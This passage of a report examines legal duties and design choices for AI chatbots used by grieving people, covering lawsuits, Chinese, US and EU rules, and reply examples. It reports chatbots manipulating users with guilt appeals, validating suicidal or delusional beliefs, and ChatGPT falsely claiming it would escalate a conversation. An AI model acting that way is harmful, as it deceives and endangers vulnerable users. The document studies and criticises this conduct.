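Duty may be the easiest element for her to prove. She used the product as the company intended, and a company that sells companionship can foresee that some customers will be lonely or grieving. She had also told the chatbot about the death. McGuireWoods reports that Shamblin's family similarly argues that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating him.

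The company would reply that no employee read her messages, and that storing a sentence is different from knowing what it means. This defence has some force against a claim that staff should have phoned her daughter, but much less against a claim that the chatbot was badly designed, because the company could have decided in advance how it would treat anyone who mentions a death. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) makes a related moral argument that a chatbot company, unlike a novelist whose book is already with readers, can watch how people use its product and update it.

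Breach depends on what the chatbot did. If it listened to a grieving woman, remembered her husband's name and suggested she call her daughter, her claim is weak. Her claim is much stronger if it told her that nobody else understood her, or made her feel guilty for leaving. An audit found this kind of manipulation on all five major companion platforms it examined, so she could argue that the company had ample opportunity to notice the problem.

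In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Courts seldom calculate this, but the formula is useful for comparing precautions. If a change to the chatbot's goodbye messages costs $1 per grieving user and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 injury, P times L is $5. That is more than the $1 burden, so leaving the change out is careless.

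A company that removed guilt appeals would lose little except the extra use they produce. Limiting every bereaved user to half an hour a day would be far more burdensome, because it would deprive many people of comfort to protect a few. Margaret should therefore base her case on manipulation. She would find it harder to argue that the company should have limited her conversations, particularly as there is no settled industry standard for bereaved users.

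Her claim is most likely to fail on causation. She has to show that she would probably have avoided the depression if the company had taken proper care. But loneliness roughly doubles among women in the first year after a husband's death, with or without a chatbot. Depression can also make people withdraw, so she may have turned to the chatbot because she was already becoming ill.

Her case would be helped a little by the finding that the widowed Australians usually saw more of other people after the death. Her chat logs could help much more. If the chatbot urged her to stay home one Sunday and she cancelled lunch ten minutes later, a jury could infer that she cancelled because of what the chatbot said.

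Statistics are unlikely to prove that a chatbot harmed a particular grieving user. Some American courts accept them as proof that an exposure caused a particular person's illness if the exposure at least doubles the risk. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, it accounts for (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people, which is half when R is 2 but only a sixth when R is 1.2. Nobody has measured R for bereaved people who use chatbots, and the associations found among chatbot users in general are small.

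Proving damage is another obstacle. English judges compensate people for a recognised psychiatric illness, but not for sorrow or loneliness alone. American courts vary but also restrict claims for purely emotional harm. Margaret's diagnosis of depression makes her claim possible, though the months without seeing her daughter may be the loss that matters most to her.

This gives the dispute over diagnosing grief some legal importance, since a mourner with prolonged grief disorder has a recognised illness. But the disorder would be an awkward basis for a claim, because its definition requires a death and the company would say that the death caused the illness.

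If Margaret overcomes these obstacles, her grief does not excuse the company. Under the eggshell skull rule, a careless defendant has to pay for the injury it caused even if a sturdier person would have suffered less. The company would not have to pay for the grief she would have felt anyway, but separating the two would take a lot of expert testimony.

### What courts have decided so far

The leading suits mostly concern suicide, violence and delusions, not grief. They still matter to bereaved users because they test whether companies owe vulnerable people any legal duty.

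Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become deeply invested in a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*). Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

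In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including claims against Google. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the judge did not accept, at that early stage, that the constitutional right to free speech necessarily protects a language model's output. They add that the judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas in its messages.

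The difference between design and ideas would shape how Margaret's lawyers wrote her complaint. Objecting to something the chatbot said about heaven would invite a free speech defence, so they might instead object to a design feature, such as one that sends pleading messages whenever a user tries to leave.

The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her case. Singer and Sheehan reported in February 2026 that the parties had settled, so no jury decided whether Character.AI or Google had been careless. Other courts don't have to follow a settlement.

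Most of the lawsuits since then have been against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Other families and users later sued as well. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), although the National Law Review counted 12.

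National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordinating the cases lets one judge handle their shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff still has to prove what caused their own injury.

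*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits of this kind by July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

A separate case in federal court concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to pause the case while the state cases continued. One reason, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, is that liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and a company may know more about suicide than about violence toward others.

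The same reasoning could hurt a bereaved user's case. Evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could worsen suicidal thoughts would not prove that it knew about any danger to mourners. But now that psychiatrists have published an account of how Ms. A came to believe she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, a company would find it harder to call a similar episode unforeseeable.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This argument is stronger when a user harms strangers than when the person harmed is a user who has told the chatbot about her life for months.

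Eight state attorneys general have also filed suits against OpenAI, which were separate but coordinated, on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their accusations resemble those the states had made against Meta, which settled in August. Private plaintiffs sued in the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three new cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

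None of these rulings establishes that a company owes an adult extra care because of something the adult told its chatbot. Until an appeal court addresses that question, the case for a provider's duty toward a grieving user is a reasonable argument from old principles that no decision directly supports.

### What triggers a duty under chatbot laws

Legislators can create duties without waiting for the courts, and several have written rules for companion chatbots. The table compares what triggers a provider's duty to act for a user.

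| Law | Suicidal talk | Age | Dependence | Bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Refer the user to crisis services | Extra protection for users known to be minors | No separate duty | None |
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 (2025) | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | No separate duty | No separate duty | None |
| China, draft (December 2025) | Have a human take over the conversation | Emergency contacts for minors and older people | Assess it and intervene | No imitation of an older user's relatives |
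| China, final rules (in force July 2026) | Offer help and alert a guardian or emergency contact | No virtual relatives or partners for minors, and safety guidance for older people | Remind the user that the replies come from AI | None |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | No separate duty | No exploitation of vulnerability due to age | No separate duty | None |

Suicidal talk is the most common trigger for these laws, and a sensible minimum. Some bereaved people become suicidal, and the laws would protect them as they protect anyone else. But Margaret never mentions suicide, so the American laws mostly require the company to make clear that she is talking to software, which she already knows.

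California lets users sue a company for damages if it breaks the state's law. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with China, where the Cyberspace Administration enforces detailed rules. The Californian approach lets companies choose their own safeguards, but they may have to pay if something goes wrong. The right to sue helps Margaret only if the company has broken one of the law's specific requirements, and none of them is about grief or withdrawal from family.

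### China's change of mind about simulated relatives

The Chinese draft came closest to regulating grief directly. It would have banned AI systems from imitating an older user's relatives, living or dead. A 75-year-old widower could not have talked to a simulation of his wife, even if he understood it was a simulation and had planned it with her before she died.

The final rules dropped the ban. Instead, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must guide older people toward healthy use, display prominent safety warnings and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. The rules also encourage companies to develop companionship for older people, which may help explain why the ban disappeared.

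Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners at all. This rule depends on age, so a 16-year-old whose mother has died cannot lawfully get a simulation of her from a companion service. That strictness seems defensible given how little anyone knows about how simulations affect bereaved children, and how often these children develop prolonged grief disorder.

The Chinese rule most relevant to Margaret's situation prohibits providers from pandering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships (full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). This describes her complaint almost exactly. The rule would not cover a chatbot that merely kept her company, and it doesn't require her to have a psychiatric illness.

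Several other Chinese requirements would help a mourner even though nobody wrote them with grief in mind:

- When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going.
- Users must be able to copy their chat history, so a widow could keep her conversations with a simulation.
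- A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance, or announce the closure promptly if it can't.

The last of these has a large gap, because the rules set no minimum notice.

The fines are also small. According to Latham & Watkins, they run from about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious cases or refusal to correct a problem, and reach about $30,000 when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. They do not compensate the user. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

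### Who counts as vulnerable

Xin (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that American laws leave users to decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China recognises that users become vulnerable in these relationships. The comparison is fair to the draft Chinese rules that Xin examined, but the final rules give special protection only to the young and the old.

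Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise that choice. They want the rules to take account of a user's mental condition as well as age. Before a user could turn on a highly immersive feature, such as a custom AI partner, the provider would assess the user's risk and adjust the service to match. It would repeat the assessment if the user's behaviour changed markedly, and users could challenge the result before a human reviewer. In principle, a high risk score would limit features rather than bar the person from the service.

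The repeated assessments make sense for grief, which changes from month to month. The categories fit less well, because Dong and Wang propose adding people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, and a newly bereaved widow usually has neither. She could also find it insulting to have to pass a psychological test before talking about her husband.

European law has a similar gap. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Margaret might argue that a companion exploited her age, but a widow of 40 would have to argue that bereavement is a social situation. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning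 would probably exclude grief, though a company that manipulates a mourner could still break the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques.

*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) describes a problem with laws like the EU AI Act, which assume that regulators can name the vulnerable groups in advance. Some weaknesses develop through repeated conversations with a chatbot, so nobody could fully specify them beforehand. The paper calls these "emergent vulnerabilities". In January, Margaret belongs to no vulnerable group except by age. By June she is vulnerable partly because her husband has died and partly because the chatbot has become the one she talks to.

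It is also unclear which products these laws cover. Most grieving users probably talk to general assistants, and Singer and Sheehan note that the Californian and New York laws leave some doubt about whether they apply to those. China's final rules exclude tools for work, study and answering questions unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that helps a widow write a funeral notice would be exempt, but it might not be if she came back every night to talk about her husband.

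Defining companion chatbots by their behaviour could discourage companies from making chatbots kind. New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers the user, raises emotional topics unprompted and keeps up a personal dialogue. In China, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing has proposed that a system engages in "emotional interaction" if it meets any two of three criteria: it recognises emotions, it changes its replies as a result, and it shows a structured empathetic style. An assistant that noticed a user's grief and answered more gently could qualify, while one that responded to a death with a list of probate forms would not, so a cautious company might prefer the less kind response.

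### Bereavement in British financial regulation

Banks and insurers have dealt with bereaved customers for much longer than chatbot companies have. Their UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), already treats bereavement as a possible reason for extra care.

In 2021 guidance, the FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA groups the causes of vulnerability under poor health, life events, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as weak literacy or digital skills. Bereavement is one of the life events, along with job loss and relationship breakdown.

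A customer can be vulnerable without a diagnosis, and vulnerability can be temporary. A widow who phones her bank about a joint account may need more time, a repeated explanation, or one member of staff who already knows about the death. Six months later she may need none of this. The FCA expects firms to understand what their vulnerable customers need, train staff to recognise signs of vulnerability, consider these customers' needs when designing products, and check whether they get good results.

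A broader set of rules called the Consumer Duty has applied since July 2023. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. This idea is also central to negligence, where the hardest step is proving causation. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA can act against a firm for a badly designed process without proving that it caused a particular widow's loss. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation.

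A 2025 FCA review found that many firms had improved their support for vulnerable customers, but some could not show from their own monitoring whether these customers were getting good outcomes. Some also gave vulnerability too little thought when they designed products and services. The FCA decided not to rewrite the guidance because it judged that firms needed to apply it better.

Chatbot companies are likely to have the same trouble with monitoring. They can easily count how many users saw a message about grief support, but it would be much more useful, and much harder, to find out whether those users were seeing more of their families three months later.

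The FCA also counts life events as a source of vulnerability, which makes the category broad. In the regulator's surveys, around half of British adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability. A duty that covers so many people has to consist mostly of mild adjustments. If banks had to refuse service to everyone the FCA considers potentially vulnerable, they would turn away around half their customers, including widows who need to pay for a funeral.

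The comparison has limits. A bank usually learns of a death because somebody needs to change an account, and it can train staff to take that call. Users tell a companion chatbot about a death because they want to talk, often when no staff are available. A bank also loses little by treating a widow well, but a chatbot provider may lose some of the use it earns money from if its chatbot persuades Margaret to go back to Sunday lunch.

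## How an assistant could behave differently toward a grieving user

A provider can change how a chatbot treats a grieving user in at least seven ways. From least to most intrusive, they are:

1. Use gentler wording and a slower pace.
2. Flatter less and invent nothing about the person who died.
3. Mention human support once.
4. Suspend engagement prompts and sales offers.
5. Offer breaks or limits that the user sets.
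6. Decline or end a simulation of the deceased.
7. Alert another person.

No published trial appears to have tested any of these behaviors on bereaved people who use chatbots. The evidence for them comes from bereavement support, from chatbot users in general and, for break reminders, from gamblers.

### Wording, pace and warmth

If a widow asks how to cancel her late husband's phone contract, an assistant can offer a sentence of sympathy, give her the first step and wait for her reply, though it might normally list every step at once. If she would rather talk about him, it can ask what he was like without giving advice.

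In 1986 the psychologists Darrin Lehman, John Ellard and Camille Wortman asked people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash what others had done that helped. They valued the chance to talk about their feelings, and contact with people who had been through something similar. Advice and encouragement to recover were among the least helpful responses. When the researchers asked people who had not been bereaved, they knew what would help, so Lehman and colleagues suspected that people say the wrong thing because facing a mourner makes them tense, which doesn't happen to a chatbot.

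Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. A provider that made its chatbot kinder to grieving users and changed nothing else could also make it more sycophantic.

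Sympathy can also become tiresome. A user who mentioned a husband's death in May may just want a lasagne recipe in June. In October 2026 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and added several pages on using context. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, models should adjust to what they know about a user without overgeneralising from it, and where possible do so silently or naturally. For a grieving user, that would mean providing the recipe without mentioning the death.

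### Flattery and invented claims about the dead

A chatbot that writes "Your father would be so proud of you" is guessing, whereas an aunt who knew him could say it as a kindness. The chatbot could instead ask what the user thinks he would have said, which leaves the answer to someone who knew him and fits the idea of a continuing bond with the dead.

A chatbot can also invent reassurance. Consider again the mourner who writes that she killed her mother by not calling the ambulance sooner. Agreeing with her would be cruel, but "there was nothing you could have done" is a medical claim the chatbot cannot support. The chatbot can truthfully point out that she is judging her decision by something she only learned afterwards. If she wants to know whether the delay mattered, her mother's doctor may be able to tell her.

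A chatbot that simulates the deceased is harder to keep truthful, since it invents nearly everything it writes. It could still avoid making up memories. When a granddaughter uploads an old photograph, the simulated grandmother could ask her about that day instead of inventing a story about it. HereAfter AI, an American company, avoids most of the problem by playing back answers that people recorded while they were alive.

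The main support for less flattery comes from the mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues, in which fewer simulated users became certain of something false when the chatbot was less sycophantic. Too much correction also has drawbacks. The woman who felt forgiven by her simulated grandmother already knew that the simulation wasn't real, so a chatbot that interrupted to remind her would have spoiled the moment without correcting any false belief.

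### An example: "I heard Dad's voice last night"

Suppose a user who has mentioned her father's death writes, "I heard Dad's voice last night." The table gives three possible replies.

| Reply | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Dismissive | "I'm sorry for your loss. Hearing voices can be a symptom of a serious mental health condition. Please contact a doctor or a crisis line." |
| Endorsing | "That's beautiful. Your dad is reaching out because he has something to tell you. Stay up tonight and listen for him, and I'll help you work out what he means." |
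| Sound | "That must have been quite a moment. How was it for you? A lot of people hear someone they've lost, and I'd be glad to hear what happened, if you feel like telling me." |

Kamp and colleagues advise clinicians to welcome such a disclosure, let the person tell the story in detail, and ask how the experience affected them and what it means to them. The dismissive reply does none of this. It also presents the experience as a likely illness, although 13% of widowed people in one study in the review and 30% in another reported it. Bereaved people in some Western countries keep these experiences to themselves partly because they fear that reaction, so she may not mention hers again to the chatbot or anyone else.

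The endorsing reply is warmer and more dangerous. It states as fact that her father is communicating, adds a purpose she never mentioned, and gives her a reason to lose sleep. ChatGPT did much the same with Ms. A when it encouraged her to look for what her brother had left behind.

Kamp and colleagues recommend an affirmative stance where appropriate, advice that a sycophantic model could easily misapply. A clinician can affirm that the experience happened and that it matters to the person without affirming an explanation of it. A good reply does the same, and it leaves open whether the voice was a comfort, because for a minority it isn't. Some hear a hostile voice, or one that continues an abusive relationship.

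It also doesn't mention illness. Kamp and colleagues recommend reassuring people about their sanity when they have raised that worry themselves, and "this doesn't mean you're going mad" could suggest the idea to someone who had not thought of it.

What she writes next should determine how the chatbot continues:

- **She found it comforting.** The chatbot can ask about her father and what the words meant to her.
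- **It frightened her.** The chatbot can tell her how common these experiences are and that they are not usually linked to mental health problems. It can also discuss ways of responding. One mourner in the review, frightened by odd noises, said "Stop that dad", and the noises stopped.
- **She asks whether it was really him.** The chatbot can say that it has no way of knowing, that people understand these experiences differently, and ask what she believes. It should respect a religious answer without claiming to confirm it.
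- **She hasn't slept for two nights and thinks he is sending her instructions.** The chatbot should say plainly that it doesn't think he is, stop exploring the messages with her, and urge her to rest and to contact a doctor or someone she trusts that day.

In one study in the review, people whose experiences were extremely positive were more distressed by their bereavement than those whose experiences were neutral or mildly pleasant, so a user's delight does not show that all is well.

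If the user had never mentioned a death, all three replies would be presumptuous. She might have found an old voicemail, or her father might be alive and have called her.

This is the best clinical advice available, but the evidence for it is limited. Kamp and colleagues based it on case studies and on what therapists and clients had found helpful, and they call for studies of whether it improves outcomes. They also wrote it for clinicians, who can hear a patient's tone of voice and follow up the next week.

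### Pointing to other people

Bereavement counselling, the obvious referral for a grieving user, does little for the average mourner. In 2008 Joseph Currier, Robert Neimeyer and Jeffrey Berman pooled 61 controlled studies of therapy and other support for bereaved people. They found a small benefit straight after the programmes and no significant benefit at follow-up. Programmes that accepted only people having marked difficulty adapting worked about as well as psychotherapy does for other problems.

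Most mourners recover without help, so control groups improve too and the programme can add little. Averaging also hides benefits to a few people. If counselling improved the condition of one mourner in ten by half a standard deviation and did nothing for the other nine, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, which most trials are too small to detect.

These results don't show that counselling harms people. In 2007 Dale Larson and William Hoyt found no sound statistical basis for a claim, once repeated by writers on grief, that counselling leaves about 38% of clients worse off. They traced the figure to an unpublished dissertation.

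Therapy designed for severe, lasting grief has much stronger evidence behind it than routine grief counseling. In a 2005 trial led by the psychiatrist Katherine Shear, 51% of patients responded to such a therapy, compared with 28% of those who received a standard treatment for depression. A chatbot therefore has good reason to mention specialist help to someone who still can't function a year after a death, but little reason to send other grieving users to a therapist. It may be better to suggest that a newly bereaved user talk to a sister or join a local group of widows.

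People may not act on a chatbot's suggestion to seek help. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock published a trial on Koko, a peer-support app, with users whose posts suggested they were in crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the services the app listed. Many others said they just wanted to chat, or that their thoughts were too intense. A short automated exchange about such obstacles increased reported use of crisis services by 23%, though only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. So a referral probably works better if it addresses the person's reason for not calling, such as not wanting to burden a sister again.

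Repeating the referral to a helpline in every message would make things worse. A mourner whose friends already change the subject when she talks about her loss would reasonably feel that the chatbot was doing the same by the fourth mention. Giving the referral once is a sensible default unless the user asks for more or her situation gets worse, but a chatbot should respond every time a user talks about suicide.

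### Prompts, sales and breaks

Engagement prompts are messages meant to bring users back or keep them from leaving, such as a notification that a companion misses them. In the experiment on guilt appeals at goodbye, the appeals kept people talking longer, so removing engagement prompts should shorten some conversations. Nobody has measured whether mourners would feel better without these prompts, but removing them would not take away anything mourners had asked for.

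OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Advertising will test that commitment, because an undertaker would pay well to appear beside a conversation about a father's funeral. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would try out ads in ChatGPT, it promised to keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, but a conversation about a funeral does not clearly belong to any of these.

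A blanket suspension of commercial messages could backfire. If a widow's subscription is about to lapse and the company will then delete her simulated husband, she needs to know, even though the notice is also a sales offer. The company should send the notice in its own name and in plain words, never in the simulated husband's voice.

Several providers already offer break reminders. ChatGPT shows them during long sessions, according to OpenAI. In July 2026 Anthropic launched Reflect, a panel that shows people how they use its assistant, Claude. Users can set quiet hours and schedule break reminders, and can switch both off (InternetUA, *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування*, 2026). The panel also includes questions, such as what the user wants to keep doing alone even if Claude would be quicker.

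Gambling research suggests that a reminder alone has little effect. In a 2015 study by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths, an online casino showed slot-machine players a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. Only 0.67% stopped after a plain message, compared with 1.39% when the message added that few people play for so long and that a break often helps. Most mourners are not compulsive users, so they may be readier to stop, but a provider shouldn't expect a pop-up to do much for compulsive ones.

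It is also unclear whether less time is the right aim. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. The study wasn't about bereaved people, and it can't show which came first. Its finding is consistent with the survey by Liu and colleagues, in which heavy users included both people who were doing well and people who were not.

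When a grieving user chats may matter more than how long. Quiet hours starting at midnight would help someone like Ms. A, who spent her second sleepless night typing to ChatGPT, but they could also shut out a widow at 3 a.m., when nobody else is awake. If the widow sets the hours herself and can override them with one tap, she can decide each night whether to keep chatting. However, a very tired or manic user will probably override them, so user-set limits protect least in the most dangerous cases.

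### Declining or ending a simulation

A provider can stop a chatbot from speaking as a dead person for all users, stop it only for some, or end a simulation that is already running. There is almost no evidence on how any of these choices affects mourners. Interviews show that some people find comfort in simulations and others regret them, and a provider can't tell in advance how a particular user will react.

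Refusing to imitate a dead person is easiest to justify when the user is a child. It is harder to enforce with adults, who can tell any general assistant to "talk to me like my mum". A firm refusal may also send a user to a service with fewer safeguards.

Project December sold each chatbot with a fixed number of exchanges, so every simulation eventually ran out. This limit encouraged people to use their exchanges carefully, but it was also a pricing scheme, and users could buy another chatbot. In 2021 OpenAI ended the service's access to GPT-3 after its creator, Jason Rohrer, refused to add monitoring and content filters. OpenAI was concerned about open-ended chatbots in general, and its decision had little to do with grief.

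Character.AI has removed simulations of the dead when relatives objected. In 2024 Drew Crecente found that a stranger had made a chatbot of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered 18 years earlier. The company deleted it for breaking its rules on impersonation. Such a rule protects a family from strangers, but it gives little guidance for cases where a father wants to make the chatbot himself.

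Two Cambridge researchers, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, proposed more specific limits in 2024. They would allow only adults to use simulations of the dead and require a dignified way of retiring them, such as a digital funeral. In one of their hypothetical cases, a parent secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a simulation of themselves. After the parent dies, the grown children start receiving messages from it. One child wants the messages to stop, but the contract doesn't allow that. At a minimum, a provider should let mourners end a simulation whenever they want.

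Ending a widow's simulation of her husband against her wishes is much riskier, since some users grieve even when a companion is updated, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The best reason to intervene is that she has come to believe the simulation is her husband, because each new message in his voice would seem to confirm it. Even then, the chatbot can first drop the persona and reply as itself. It could say that it is a program, can't pass on anything from her husband, and is worried about her. She would keep the conversations and could return to the simulation later, perhaps after she had slept and spoken to someone.

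### Alerting another person

In a narrow set of high-risk situations, ChatGPT already alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). The alert contains limited information, and parents can't read the conversations. China's rules require a similar alert to a guardian or emergency contact when a user is suicidal.

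Grief alone can't justify a chatbot contacting someone else about an adult user. Many people confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, identifies anonymity and not burdening other people as two of the attractions. A mourner who learned that her chatbot might phone her daughter would probably tell it less, and might not confide in anyone else.

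A newly widowed user's emergency contact may well be her late husband, so any provider that offers alerts should ask for a new contact after a death and leave the choice to her.

Chatbots have also claimed to raise alarms when they couldn't. In 2025, ChatGPT spent weeks persuading Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to tell OpenAI, ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally". *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) shows that this was false. A grieving user who believed help was coming might stop looking for it, so a chatbot without an alert system must never suggest that it has one.

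### What providers' policies cover

OpenAI now organises its Model Spec around five values, two of which are care and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Suppose a widower wants help selling his house three weeks after his wife's death. In a passage of the Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI tells the model to raise considerations a user might overlook, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The assistant could ask whether the sale has to happen this month, then help him if he says yes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what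 to do in difficult cases, which is a drawback for a subject like grief.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, had a rule called "Respect real-world ties" that neither developers nor users could override. It banned any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. In one of its examples, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand. In the approved reply, the assistant sympathises, says that friends who don't get it may still care, and suggests talking to them or to someone else the user trusts. This reply would also work well for a mourner who is starting to withdraw. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in practice to the version it replaced.

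Models don't always follow company policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies to distressed users by 65 to 80%, though OpenAI defined what counted as unsatisfactory. OpenAI says it has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It also reports that the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on broader tests of how well its models follow the Spec, so perhaps one reply in seven still fell short.

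Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals. The January 2026 version said Claude should support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support. It also let users tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles if there were no signs of risk, which is a sensible way to avoid repeated referrals. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has set a firmer limit, saying that Claude "can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*, though she did not mention the role of a dead parent.

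Companion chatbot companies rely more on age limits and disclaimers. In December 2024 Character.AI announced a notification after an hour of continuous use and clearer reminders that its characters are not real people. It stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Replika is for adults, and its terms state that it does not provide medical care. Replika grew out of a chatbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built from the text messages of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. Even so, neither company is known to have a policy for bereaved adults.

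### Which changes need a signal

Some safeguards can apply to every user, while others depend on a life-transition signal, meaning anything in a user's words or behaviour that indicates a major change such as a death. Universal safeguards don't depend on detecting grief, so they avoid the risk of overlooking a grieving user or mistaking someone else for one.

| Change | Who should get it | What sets it off |
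|---|---|---|
| Gentler wording | Anyone who mentions a death | The current conversation |
| No flattery or invented claims presented as fact | Everyone | Nothing |
| Human support mentioned once | Users who describe trouble coping | The current conversation |
| No guilt appeals or pleading | Everyone | Nothing |
| No sales offers | Grieving users, and everyone who uses a simulation of the deceased | A stored signal or a setting |
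| Breaks and limits | Everyone who wants them | The user's choice |
| Refusing or interrupting a simulation | Minors, and users who take it for the dead person | Age, or the current conversation |
| Alerting someone | Users in immediate danger | Signs of danger, whatever the cause |

Only one of these measures, suspending ordinary sales offers, requires the provider to remember that a user is bereaved. The others can apply to everyone or respond to what the user has just written or chosen. The measures would have covered Daskalov, Nolan and Ms. A.

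Elgan makes a similar argument about age. OpenAI bars its teen version of ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, and he takes this as proof that the company could do the same for adults and chooses not to. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some adults want a companion that professes affection, but probably few want one that makes them feel guilty for logging off.

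Universal rules need exceptions for fiction. A novelist writing a ghost story needs the dead father to speak and reveal things that nobody knew. The rule against invented claims should therefore apply only to what a chatbot presents as true, and the chatbot has to distinguish a user who is writing a story from one who is trying to talk to her own dead father.

For the remaining case, a provider could give users a setting that pauses promotions and reminders about a named person, so that a widower doesn't get a suggestion to buy his wife an anniversary gift. He could turn the setting on when he was ready and off when he no longer needed it. Many people won't look for such a setting in the week of a funeral, so an assistant that has just helped write the eulogy could offer it.

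## Recognising grief in conversation, and the cost of errors

An assistant that has just helped write a eulogy can be fairly sure that someone has died. Most signs of a life transition are weaker. A user may ask how to close another person's bank account, or start writing at 4 a.m. after months of daytime questions, but neither proves that someone has died.

### A stated loss, an inferred loss and a need for help

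A user who writes "My mum died on Tuesday" has stated a loss. When a user asks about probate, or switches from "we" to "I" in messages about the weekend, the provider can only infer a loss, and a divorce could explain both. Nor can a provider tell whether users need help from whether they mention a death, since a widow who mentions her husband's may be managing well and a man who never mentions his wife's may be unable to get out of bed.

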